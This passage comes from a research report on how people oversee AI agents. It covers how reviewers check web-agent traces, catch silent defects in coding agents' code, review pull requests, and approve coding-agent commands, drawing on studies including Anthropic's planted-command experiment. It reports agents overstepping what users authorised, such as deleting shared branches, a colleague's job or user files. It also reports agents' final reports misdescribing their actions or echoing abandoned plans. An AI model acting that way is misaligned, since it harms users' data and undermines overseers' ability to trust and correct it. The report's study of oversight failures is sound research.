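People who accepted a wrong answer often gave the agent's method as their reason. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and resembled what they might have done themselves. A flowchart helps people judge the method and can expose a missing step. One participant, checking a list of Yellowstone hikes recommended by people with children, saw that the agent had never checked whether the reviews mentioned children. But an agent can also choose the right steps and carry one out badly, for instance by opening the correct page and overlooking half of it. The flowchart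 then looks the same as it would for a correct answer. In the fly experiment that Passi and Singh described, reviewers instead had a correct number from an unsound method.

Evidence could mislead participants in the same way. Some trusted a wrong answer because it came with supporting screenshots, and several didn't open all of them.

The specification directed attention to the result and showed what the agent had failed to find. One participant said the other two displays conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". However, several people felt lost without the sequence of steps. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Some of the specification's advantage may therefore have come from people spending longer and reading more of the original record.

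The ranking of the displays is shaky because each display was tested on different questions. One of the flowchart's wrong answers was a plausible link to the wrong genome database. One of the specification's was that no gym near a park in Manhattan offered classes before 7 a.m., which a reader might doubt without any display. "Insufficient information" also counted as a correct verdict on both of the citation display's wrong answers, but on only one of the two for each other display. The best and worst displays differed by only six verdicts.

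### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement now had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted the important part. Another link opened the website.

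Twelve new participants each checked eight answers from agent runs that used GPT-5, four with Magentic-UI's standard trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. This time the researchers balanced the questions across the two interfaces.

| | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
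|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when the person caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when the person missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People caught errors 41 seconds sooner with the new interface. Individual times typically varied by about a minute, so the gain is about two thirds of the normal variation. By convention, a Hedges' *g* of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Accuracy differed by two verdicts out of 48.

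The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface, so neither of those two verdicts came from catching an extra error. Participants rejected two correct answers with the standard trace and none with the new interface, so the redesign prevented at most two mistaken rejections.

The new interface had a larger effect on confidence. With the standard trace, people who missed an error rated their confidence at 3.6 on average, compared with 5.0 for those who accepted a correct answer, so an organisation could have caught some errors by asking for a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure. With the new interface, the two ratings were 4.8 and 4.7, so a reviewer's confidence no longer helped to identify mistaken approvals.

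Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks misled participants. The researchers prepared the marks by hand but based them on the agent's reasoning, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. In one task, the agent had to identify which of Apple's directors had not held a top executive position at their companies when they joined the board. It named only Susan Wagner, omitting Wanda Austin and Ronald Sugar. A reader could confirm everything about Wagner without discovering the omissions. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

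With only twelve participants, these results are uncertain. The interval for time includes zero, and the interval for confidence barely excludes it. Even if the 24 judgements behind the detection rate were independent, they would fit a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. Detection could be lower in ordinary use, because the participants knew agents well and were told to look for errors, and several said they wouldn't make this much effort in everyday life. But people might catch some errors more easily when the question is their own. A parent planning a real trip, for example, might notice a strange ticket price at once. Many participants also redid the task in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

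The models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, are also well behind current systems. A stronger agent would presumably overlook fewer prices and directors, but people wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of the remaining errors, which could easily be the less obvious ones. None of the three studies tested this.

Other redesigns have had somewhat better results. Zhang and colleagues replaced the agent's summary with working copies of the web pages it had relied on, keeping the agent's filters and search terms. In their study of 14 people, this reduced time and effort on the tasks that participants completed correctly. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a gain in accuracy as well. Its 20 participants, who had all used coding agents, understood runs and located errors better with a redesigned display than with the tool's own terminal output. A plain terminal log is probably easier to improve on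 than Magentic-UI's trace, which already had screenshots and summaries.

### Seeing the work without relying on the agent

The summaries in the second and third studies repeated the agent's account of its work even where that account was wrong. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can "independently see into the loop". They object that current systems present their processing in the system's own terms, and argue that design should start from what the person needs to understand.

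Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent can misreport what a tool returned or invent a tool that doesn't exist. When several models plan, act and evaluate in turn, important information can also disappear before it reaches the user. Training could make these problems worse, because developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success, and a tired user may approve whatever is fluent and quick to skim. A system that learns from those approvals could get better at producing confident summaries without getting better at the task. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop but don't measure it in a working product.

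Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. Where the records allowed, they compared the agent's stated plan and final report with the surrounding software's log of its actions. The reports mentioned about one logged action in eleven. This low figure isn't alarming in itself, because a summary should be short and the method matched each statement to at most one action. But reports were about equally incomplete whether or not the user later had to correct the agent, which is more worrying because a reader can't treat a thin report as a warning. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than what it had done. If web agents do the same, someone who accepts an answer because the process sounds reasonable may be judging a plan that the agent abandoned.

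For an independent view of what a web agent did, a reviewer could use the software's log, the shopping cart or the ticket page itself. Some of the comparison could be automatic. *ReUseIt* (2025), whose study participants could lose trust in a web agent that misreported its own behaviour, suggests flagging any mismatch between an agent's summary and the state of the page. That would have exposed the missing item in the pizza order. It would not have helped with the aquarium, because the page did show the non-resident price. For that, a reviewer needs a list of the agent's assumptions, including those the agent didn't recognise as assumptions.

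Automatic checks also make mistakes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to decide whether the log supported the claims in a report, then checked 99 of the harder cases by hand. The model had marked as supported 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder found unsupported, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts. The tool that Zhang and colleagues built to pick out relevant pages was more reliable, but about one in five of the pages it selected was irrelevant, and it missed about one in seven of the relevant ones. It also chooses only from pages the agent visited, so it can't find a better source that the agent never opened.

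Mitchell and colleagues propose periodic audits that compare agents' summaries with the raw logs, and planted errors to test the reviewers. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people work towards it.

The main drawback of checking is probably the time it takes the reviewer. In the second study, participants estimated that doing each task themselves would take just over seven minutes on average. Checking the agent's answer took them between six and a half and nine minutes, although thinking aloud and writing down their reasons slowed them. Redoing the whole task is the most independent check available, but it uses up the time the agent was supposed to save.

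A rough calculation shows when a more independent check might be worth paying for. Reviewers in the third study spent about four minutes reading each trace and caught 54% of wrong answers. The two researchers who labelled the relevant steps for Zhang and colleagues spent about 20 hours on 96 runs, or 12.5 minutes per run. Suppose an independent check takes 12.5 minutes and, generously, catches every error. If a reviewer costs £15 an hour and one answer in ten is wrong, reading traces costs about £19 for each error caught, and independent checks cost about £31. Ignoring false stops, each additional error caught by switching to independent checks costs about £46, which few people would pay to correct an error as minor as a missing tuna recipe.

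## Reviewing a coding agent's work when the defect is hidden

To check a web agent's answer independently, a reviewer often has to redo the task. Code is easier to check in one way, because a reviewer can run it to see whether the output is right and write automated tests that run on every change. But a test covers only the cases somebody thought of, so wrong code can still pass. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects of this kind in a coding agent's work and counted how often people found them.

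### An experiment with planted defects

The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote one function, for example to merge overlapping class times or work out members' bills. The agent's edits went straight into the file. Participants could read and change the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They could move on only when the code passed automated checks whose contents they couldn't see. They were warned in the instructions that the checks covered basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

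Each participant did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, had a silent defect in two and failed visibly in two. Code with a silent defect passed all the checks, while a visible failure appeared as failed checks with a comment beside them explaining the problem. The tasks came in two rounds of three, one of each kind, and the order varied between participants. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

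In the billing task, the function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The version with a visible failure returned an empty result even when there were charges to add up, which nobody could mistake for a bill. The version with a silent defect treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. With invented amounts, the tests a reviewer might try look like this:

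| Test | Correct total | Total from the defective code |
|---|---|---|
| £40 charge | £40 | £40 |
| £40 charge, and a £15 charge that was cancelled | £40 | £40 |
| £40 charge, then a £40 refund | £0 | £40 |

Testing a cancelled charge is sensible, but both versions give the same total. The test has to include a refund to reveal the defect, and a refund equal to the charge makes the error obvious because the total should be zero. A reviewer could also find the defect by reading the line that handles refunds.

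Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), excluding one attempt that had no usable result. The rate varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | What the silent defect did | Fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Waitlist | Kept a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
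| Equipment | Kept a machine's first-listed status, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Attendance | Dropped members who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Conflicts | Merged back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |

The defect in the conflicts task was one extra character, "<=" where the code needed "<". Different defects could have produced an overall rate well above or below 39%, so the figure is a poor estimate of how many silent defects programmers catch in general. The experiment does show that people who can run the code and know the checks are incomplete still miss many defects that one short test would expose.

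The rate also rose from 10 of 36 in the first round (28%) to 18 of 35 in the second (51%). By then participants had seen their results, and many had learned that a solution they thought was finished was wrong. One said that failing a task made them suspect "a trap in the questions". The improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks, but they couldn't tell from this design how much came from suspicion and how much from practice. The first-round figure is probably the better estimate for a programmer who has no particular reason to expect a defect.

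### Where the checking went wrong

Few participants simply clicked through. In 65 of the 71 attempts, they did something beyond running the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues went through their messages to the agent, test inputs and edits to find out why this so often failed. The 43 missed defects break down as follows:

| What happened | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
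| They checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| They tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| They recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 cases, the participant never tested a specific requirement that the code might have failed. Rerunning the supplied example mostly confirms what the automated checks have already shown, though general checks like this take effort and look like review to an observer. One participant who did better on the tags task noticed that the example never mixed upper and lower case, tried a mixed-case input, and saw the code fail.

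The second round supports this explanation. Participants did extra checking about as often as in the first (91% of attempts, compared with 92%), but they produced evidence of the defect in 57% of attempts, up from 42%, and recognised it in 54%, up from 31%. Only the increase in recognition was statistically significant.

Some participants asked the agent to write the tests. This can work if the person reads the tests and notices what they leave out. But an agent that has confused refunds with cancellations may well write a test that expects the wrong total. Companies take a similar risk when they have AI agents check code that the same systems wrote. In a 2026 survey of 377 engineers and team leaders by the publication LeadDev, reported by Inc. Russia, about 47% said their company does this.

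### Confidence, time and skill

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 to 34 of the 43 solutions with a missed defect (79%). In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94, so seeing their earlier failures had barely changed their confidence. If a company had required a second reviewer whenever confidence was 3 or lower, only 9 of the 43 defective solutions would have gone to one.

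*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports much the same from a larger group. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers hope that people can review a few AI-written assertions instead of the whole program. 86 Python programmers judged assertions, half of which were wrong. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, and their average confidence was around 4 out of 5 in both cases.

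That is a detection rate of 49% and a false-stop rate of 26%. If 100 of 1,000 assertions were wrong, a reviewer with these rates would catch 49 of them but also reject about 235 correct ones, so more than four in five of her rejections would be mistakes.

Overall, explanations did not affect programmers' accuracy. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were less accurate than with a complete explanation but more confident than with no explanation. As with web agents' traces, reading a plausible account seems to have made people more confident without helping them judge more accurately.

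A better question to ask a reviewer may be how thoroughly she checked. In the experiment with coding agents, 16 people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their thoroughness almost one point higher on the one they fixed. The rating was informative only when compared with the same person's usual rating, because some people describe all their checking as thorough. People also gave the rating after finishing the work, when having just fixed a defect gave them good reason to feel thorough.

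The same problem affects the most striking difference in behaviour, which was time spent. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Slower review may catch more defects, but people who found a defect also had to spend time repairing the code and testing it again. There is little reason to think that time alone is enough, since people spent longer on the conflicts task than on billing and caught far fewer defects.

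Kaufman and Murali's participants had nothing to repair, yet they still took longer when they spotted a wrong assertion (123 seconds) than when they accepted it (97 seconds). Suspicion may still explain part of this gap. When the researchers asked ten other programmers to think aloud, those who tried a counterexample usually already doubted the assertion and wanted to confirm their doubt. Neither study tested whether making people spend longer would help them detect more errors.

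Skill appears to matter, though the evidence is mixed. In the coding-agent experiment, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, who rated their own skill. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. Kaufman and Murali found no link between accuracy and programming experience, Python expertise or practice in writing assertions, so a company can't assume that its senior engineers will catch defects that others miss.

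### What a visible failure changes

When the checks failed, participants readily saw that the code was wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues give no separate detection rate for these visible failures, and one would mean little because nobody could move on until the checks passed. Participants knew from a failed check that they should look for an error, and the comment beside it showed where. When the defect was silent, the code passed the checks, and participants had to decide for themselves to be suspicious of it.

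A visible failure might also make people more careful afterwards. In interviews before the experiment, a regular AI user recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking. In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the task came directly after a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11 (9%). If caution does fade after correct work, that is worrying, because good agents produce long runs of it.

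But the evidence for it is thin, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The group with a correct task in between had only six people. Overall, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before the visible failure (39%) or after it (40%), and by the second round everybody had already met a visible failure in the first. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, because the two groups together fixed 13 defects but the overall figures imply 14. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's score becomes 2 of 11, and a simple comparison of the task counts is no longer statistically significant.

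The experiment also differs from ordinary work in ways that could raise or lower the detection rate. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, presumably far more than a good agent produces, and people watch less closely when errors are rare. But participants had no colleagues to catch what they missed, and several said they would have checked more carefully if something important had depended on the code.

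### Review at a company that doubled its output

A second person often reviews a pull request, a proposed change to shared code, before the team merges it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses 196,212 pull requests to study 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

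The company reached its target after ten months. AI accounts for much of the increase but perhaps not all of it, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. In the researchers' main estimate, AI use raised a developer's output by 46%. The added pull requests were also larger, so developers had not just split the same work into smaller pieces.

| | Before the target | By the end of the study |
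|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since good code may need no comment. But the experiment gives some reason to worry about reviewers who look at a change, see that the checks have passed and approve it.

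Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from first human review to final decision than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after adjustment for size. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The slowest tenth of merged changes took less time in early 2026 than at the 2025 peak, mainly because fewer changes went through the slower human review queue. Among merged changes that a human had commented on, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours from start to finish, compared with about 63 before the surge.

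### What a flat revert rate can show

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. One might expect it to have risen if less human review had let much worse code through. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, although the share of changes that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. Bug fixes by the same developer were more common in the week after an AI-authored change than after other changes, but so were new features, by almost the same margin, so the developers seem to have been doing more work overall rather than more bug fixing in particular.

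This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because people tend to quickly notice and revert code that crashes or breaks a page. The result is also consistent with human reviewers never having caught many of the errors that lead to reverts, or with AI reviewers now catching them instead.

A revert rate is much less informative about silent defects, because someone has to notice a defect before reverting the change that caused it. If the faulty billing function went live, the first sign might be a member's complaint weeks later. By then other code might depend on the function, and a developer would probably write a fix rather than revert the original change. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old defects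 or new ones.

Even if the share of reverts stays the same, the company has 3.1 times as many reverts when volume grows 3.1 times. Undetected defects also grow 3.1 times if error and detection rates stay the same. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. Few companies seem to have better measures. Only 22% of the respondents in LeadDev's survey said their company tracks defects discovered after release.

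### Other evidence from working teams

Reviewers at other companies face this pressure too. Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton found that AI led developers to produce 30% more code but not to complete significantly more software, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.0 to 10.5 days.

Studies of public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing and reviewing code, give less consistent results. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests there got no review, and that AI agents, not people, did most of the reviews that took place. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites their figure of 61.4% for pull requests without a human review. By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports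 that the share of agents' pull requests without any review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate for human work.

Part of the disagreement comes from how reviews are counted. *3100 Opinions* calculates a rate for each project before combining them, so that a few huge projects don't dominate the result. A pull request can also count as reviewed when only another AI agent has looked at it. Duma and colleagues warn against treating such statistics as a measure of human oversight, partly because people's comments are often instructions to an agent rather than assessments of the code.

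Agents' code isn't necessarily worse than people's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 37,623 pull requests by five coding agents with human work from the same period, December 2024 to July 2025. Projects reverted 6.1% of the pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for human code. The agents' code was, overall, less likely to contain warning signs of a security problem. A lower error rate would justify lighter review if it also held for defects nobody has found yet.

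In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones but reported checking both in largely the same ways. In LeadDev's survey, 82% said people still manually review most or all AI-written code, but 58% said they grasp only its general intent. Another 11% mainly check that it runs and passes the tests, a check that would miss every silent defect in the experiment.

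### Automated reviewers and tests of understanding

AI reviewers may be able to take over some of this work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested them on bugs from real pull requests. The five top-ranked findings from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for each change included 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before merging and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. The second figure is more impressive because those bugs had got past any review that took place. Humans and AI found different bugs, so combining them worked better than using either alone. The AI reviewers did worse on large industrial codebases. Such a benchmark can include only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, so it can't show how many of the remaining silent defects an AI reviewer would find.

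Someone also has to act on the findings. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. The AI's suggestions may have been worse, or developers may have paid them less attention. Code grew more in size and complexity after developers adopted AI suggestions than after they adopted human ones.

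Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools should show human reviewers what a passing check establishes and which requirements no test covers. In the billing task, the reviewer would have known what to try next from a note that no test included a refund. The researchers didn't test this idea, and the tool would first have to recognise the gap.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing whether the people responsible for the work understand it instead. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that output had grown while human review comments per line of code had fallen. Under their scheme for AI laboratories, independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance, much like a thesis defence. At least one of them must thoroughly understand each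 part of the design and how the code behaves. If nobody does, work on that piece stops until the team fixes this.

Such an audit would take less work than closely reviewing every change, because it covers only a sample. It also doesn't rely on how confident people feel. Someone who can explain code may still have missed its defects, and could describe the conflicts function fluently without noticing the stray "=". But an auditor who asked how the billing function handles a refund would quickly learn whether anyone had read that line.

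## Approving a coding agent's commands one at a time

A comprehension audit can wait until the code is finished, but some of an agent's mistakes do damage immediately. A coding agent runs commands on the developer's computer to write and test code, and a command might delete a database or publish a password without changing the finished code. Many coding tools therefore show the developer an approval prompt before running a command.

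Most of the data on how well this kind of approval works comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, it asked by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives examples of what a reviewer needs to catch. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated lines of work in a project. The agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to a colleague.

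Neither command would look strange in an approval prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in commercial tools show the raw command on a single line. A programmer can judge many commands from that line, but not all. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026).

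### What approval rates show

Claude Code's users approved 93% of prompts according to the March article, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests many users are clicking reflexively. They may be, but the approval rate alone can't show this, just as it couldn't for the Spanish police officers who followed 95% of recommendations. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, while a user who rejects 3% at random approves fewer but has only a 3% chance of stopping the dangerous one.

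The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, because users may have stopped reading the prompts or the agent may have started proposing better commands.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of individual commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, since a plan describes the whole job and comes up far less often than a command. But a high rejection rate doesn't establish that people reject the right plans. Developers also reject sound plans because they prefer a different approach, and most participants in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment trusted the flawed plans.

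An approval rate also excludes commands that run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tool that offers "don't ask again" after repeated approvals could therefore turn a tired user's habit into a permanent rule.

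According to The Decoder, a study that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as trust developing alongside a better sense of when to step in. In this report's terms, these users have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop.

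However, users who interrupt an agent more often don't necessarily catch more dangers, because without approval prompts they have to interrupt it to refuse anything at all. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, mostly Claude Code. The most common reason for intervening, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

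In the same survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet or outside services. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely as the rest to approve something without close review (61% compared with 67%), so careful code review doesn't guarantee that anyone is reading the commands. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might both hear of more incidents and approve more commands.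 These figures are self-reported and don't show how many dangerous commands were approved.

### One dangerous prompt in each session

To measure directly how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

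Only 143 testers refused it, a detection rate of 13.6%. Anthropic tested the same commands in auto mode, where an automated check allows or blocks each action instead of asking the user. The check blocked 937 of the commands (89%).

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding human review to the automated check would have raised the detection rate in this experiment only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands (5%) that the automated check had missed.

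The experiment also measured approval fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of all prompts, so testers late in a session may have caught little more than they would have by refusing 3% of prompts at random.

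The drop from 17% to 5% is between different testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. People who click quickly might reach 50 prompts more often, which would make the effect of fatigue look larger than it is. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether it chose at random when the dangerous command appeared. Some real decline seems likely because the drop fits what psychologists have found about vigilance, but the size of that decline is uncertain.

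There were more than a thousand testers, so chance can't explain the low overall rate. The true rate for people like these is probably between 12% and 16%. A more serious problem is that they may not behave like developers at work. They had nothing of their own to lose, whereas someone whose own database is at risk has a reason to read the prompt. There is a hint of this in Anthropic's March article, which describes 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped what an Anthropic employee had authorised. Some are on the list because the employee refused the action. People working on their own projects therefore do catch some dangers, though we can't tell from the list what share.

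Other features of the experiment probably made detection easier than it is in ordinary work. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, unlike a command that deletes a job with a plausible name. The 13.6% detection rate does not necessarily apply to all developers, but even if real developers caught three times as many dangers, they would still miss 59%.

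Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it makes the product, was about to replace the prompts, and advertises that business customers who adopt auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. It published the experiment in a product announcement and didn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. The detection rate means little without that rate, because a tester who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

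The March article gives both error rates for the automated check. An earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. It also missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overstepping, a figure Anthropic calls "the honest number". With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

### An independent test with plainer prompts

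Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiment with planted commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest independent test. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

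| How the agent got permission | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| The person approved actions selected by a model | 10.0 | 54% |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

People who were asked to approve each action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones and only about 6% of the necessary ones. That is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, probably for several reasons. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. The session ended after 18 prompts, before fatigue had much time to set in. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants had plenty of practice in refusing. The two experiments also measured different things, because people may allow an unrequested action they welcome, such as getting a lounge pass. In this group,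 88% let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport.

The second group matters most for escalation, because the model's selection happened to include all seven unrequested actions. These participants had 8 fewer prompts than people who saw everything, yet they blocked slightly less. A day of 18 prompts is too short to show the benefit of avoiding fatigue. But the result does show that sending the right action to a person doesn't reliably stop it, since people approved 46% of the unrequested actions they saw.

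People in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They picked "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted. Yan assigned some members of this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the other groups is weaker. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, which is a reason for caution when a company cites user satisfaction as evidence of good oversight.

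### Harm in real sessions

In May and June 2026, Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a live database counted as a 7. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

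Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves real work with real stakes. But users chose their own mode, and a cautious developer might choose manual approval because she is working on a live database. Manual approval would then look worse than it is because it was used for riskier work.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose 10 sessions in each mode caused serious harm, but the safety system flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 automatic ones. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes did equal harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out. It also doesn't report how often human graders agreed with the model. Random grading errors would affect both modes alike, but a model might also grade an action more leniently if its input showed that an automated check had allowed it.

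Public complaints are another source of information on failed approvals. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents mishandling files. Of these, 97 concerned Claude Code. In 158 of the 290 reports, someone had suffered confirmed harm, while the others described possible attacks or weaknesses. Among the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved permanent loss of at least some data.

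In 105 of the 290 reports, failures of user review contributed to the incident. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without prompts, and in 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action (six reports involved both). Zhong and colleagues attribute the first group to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts per session. If they are right, these cases result partly from asking too often, even though no prompt appeared when the damage happened.

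We can't tell from the reports how often approval fails, because people post when a drive is wiped but not when they read a prompt and click "no". The classification also has no separate category for people who approve a clear warning without reading it, as most of Anthropic's testers seem to have done. Still, the uninformative prompts show that some failures have nothing to do with fatigue.

### Why asking less often might catch more

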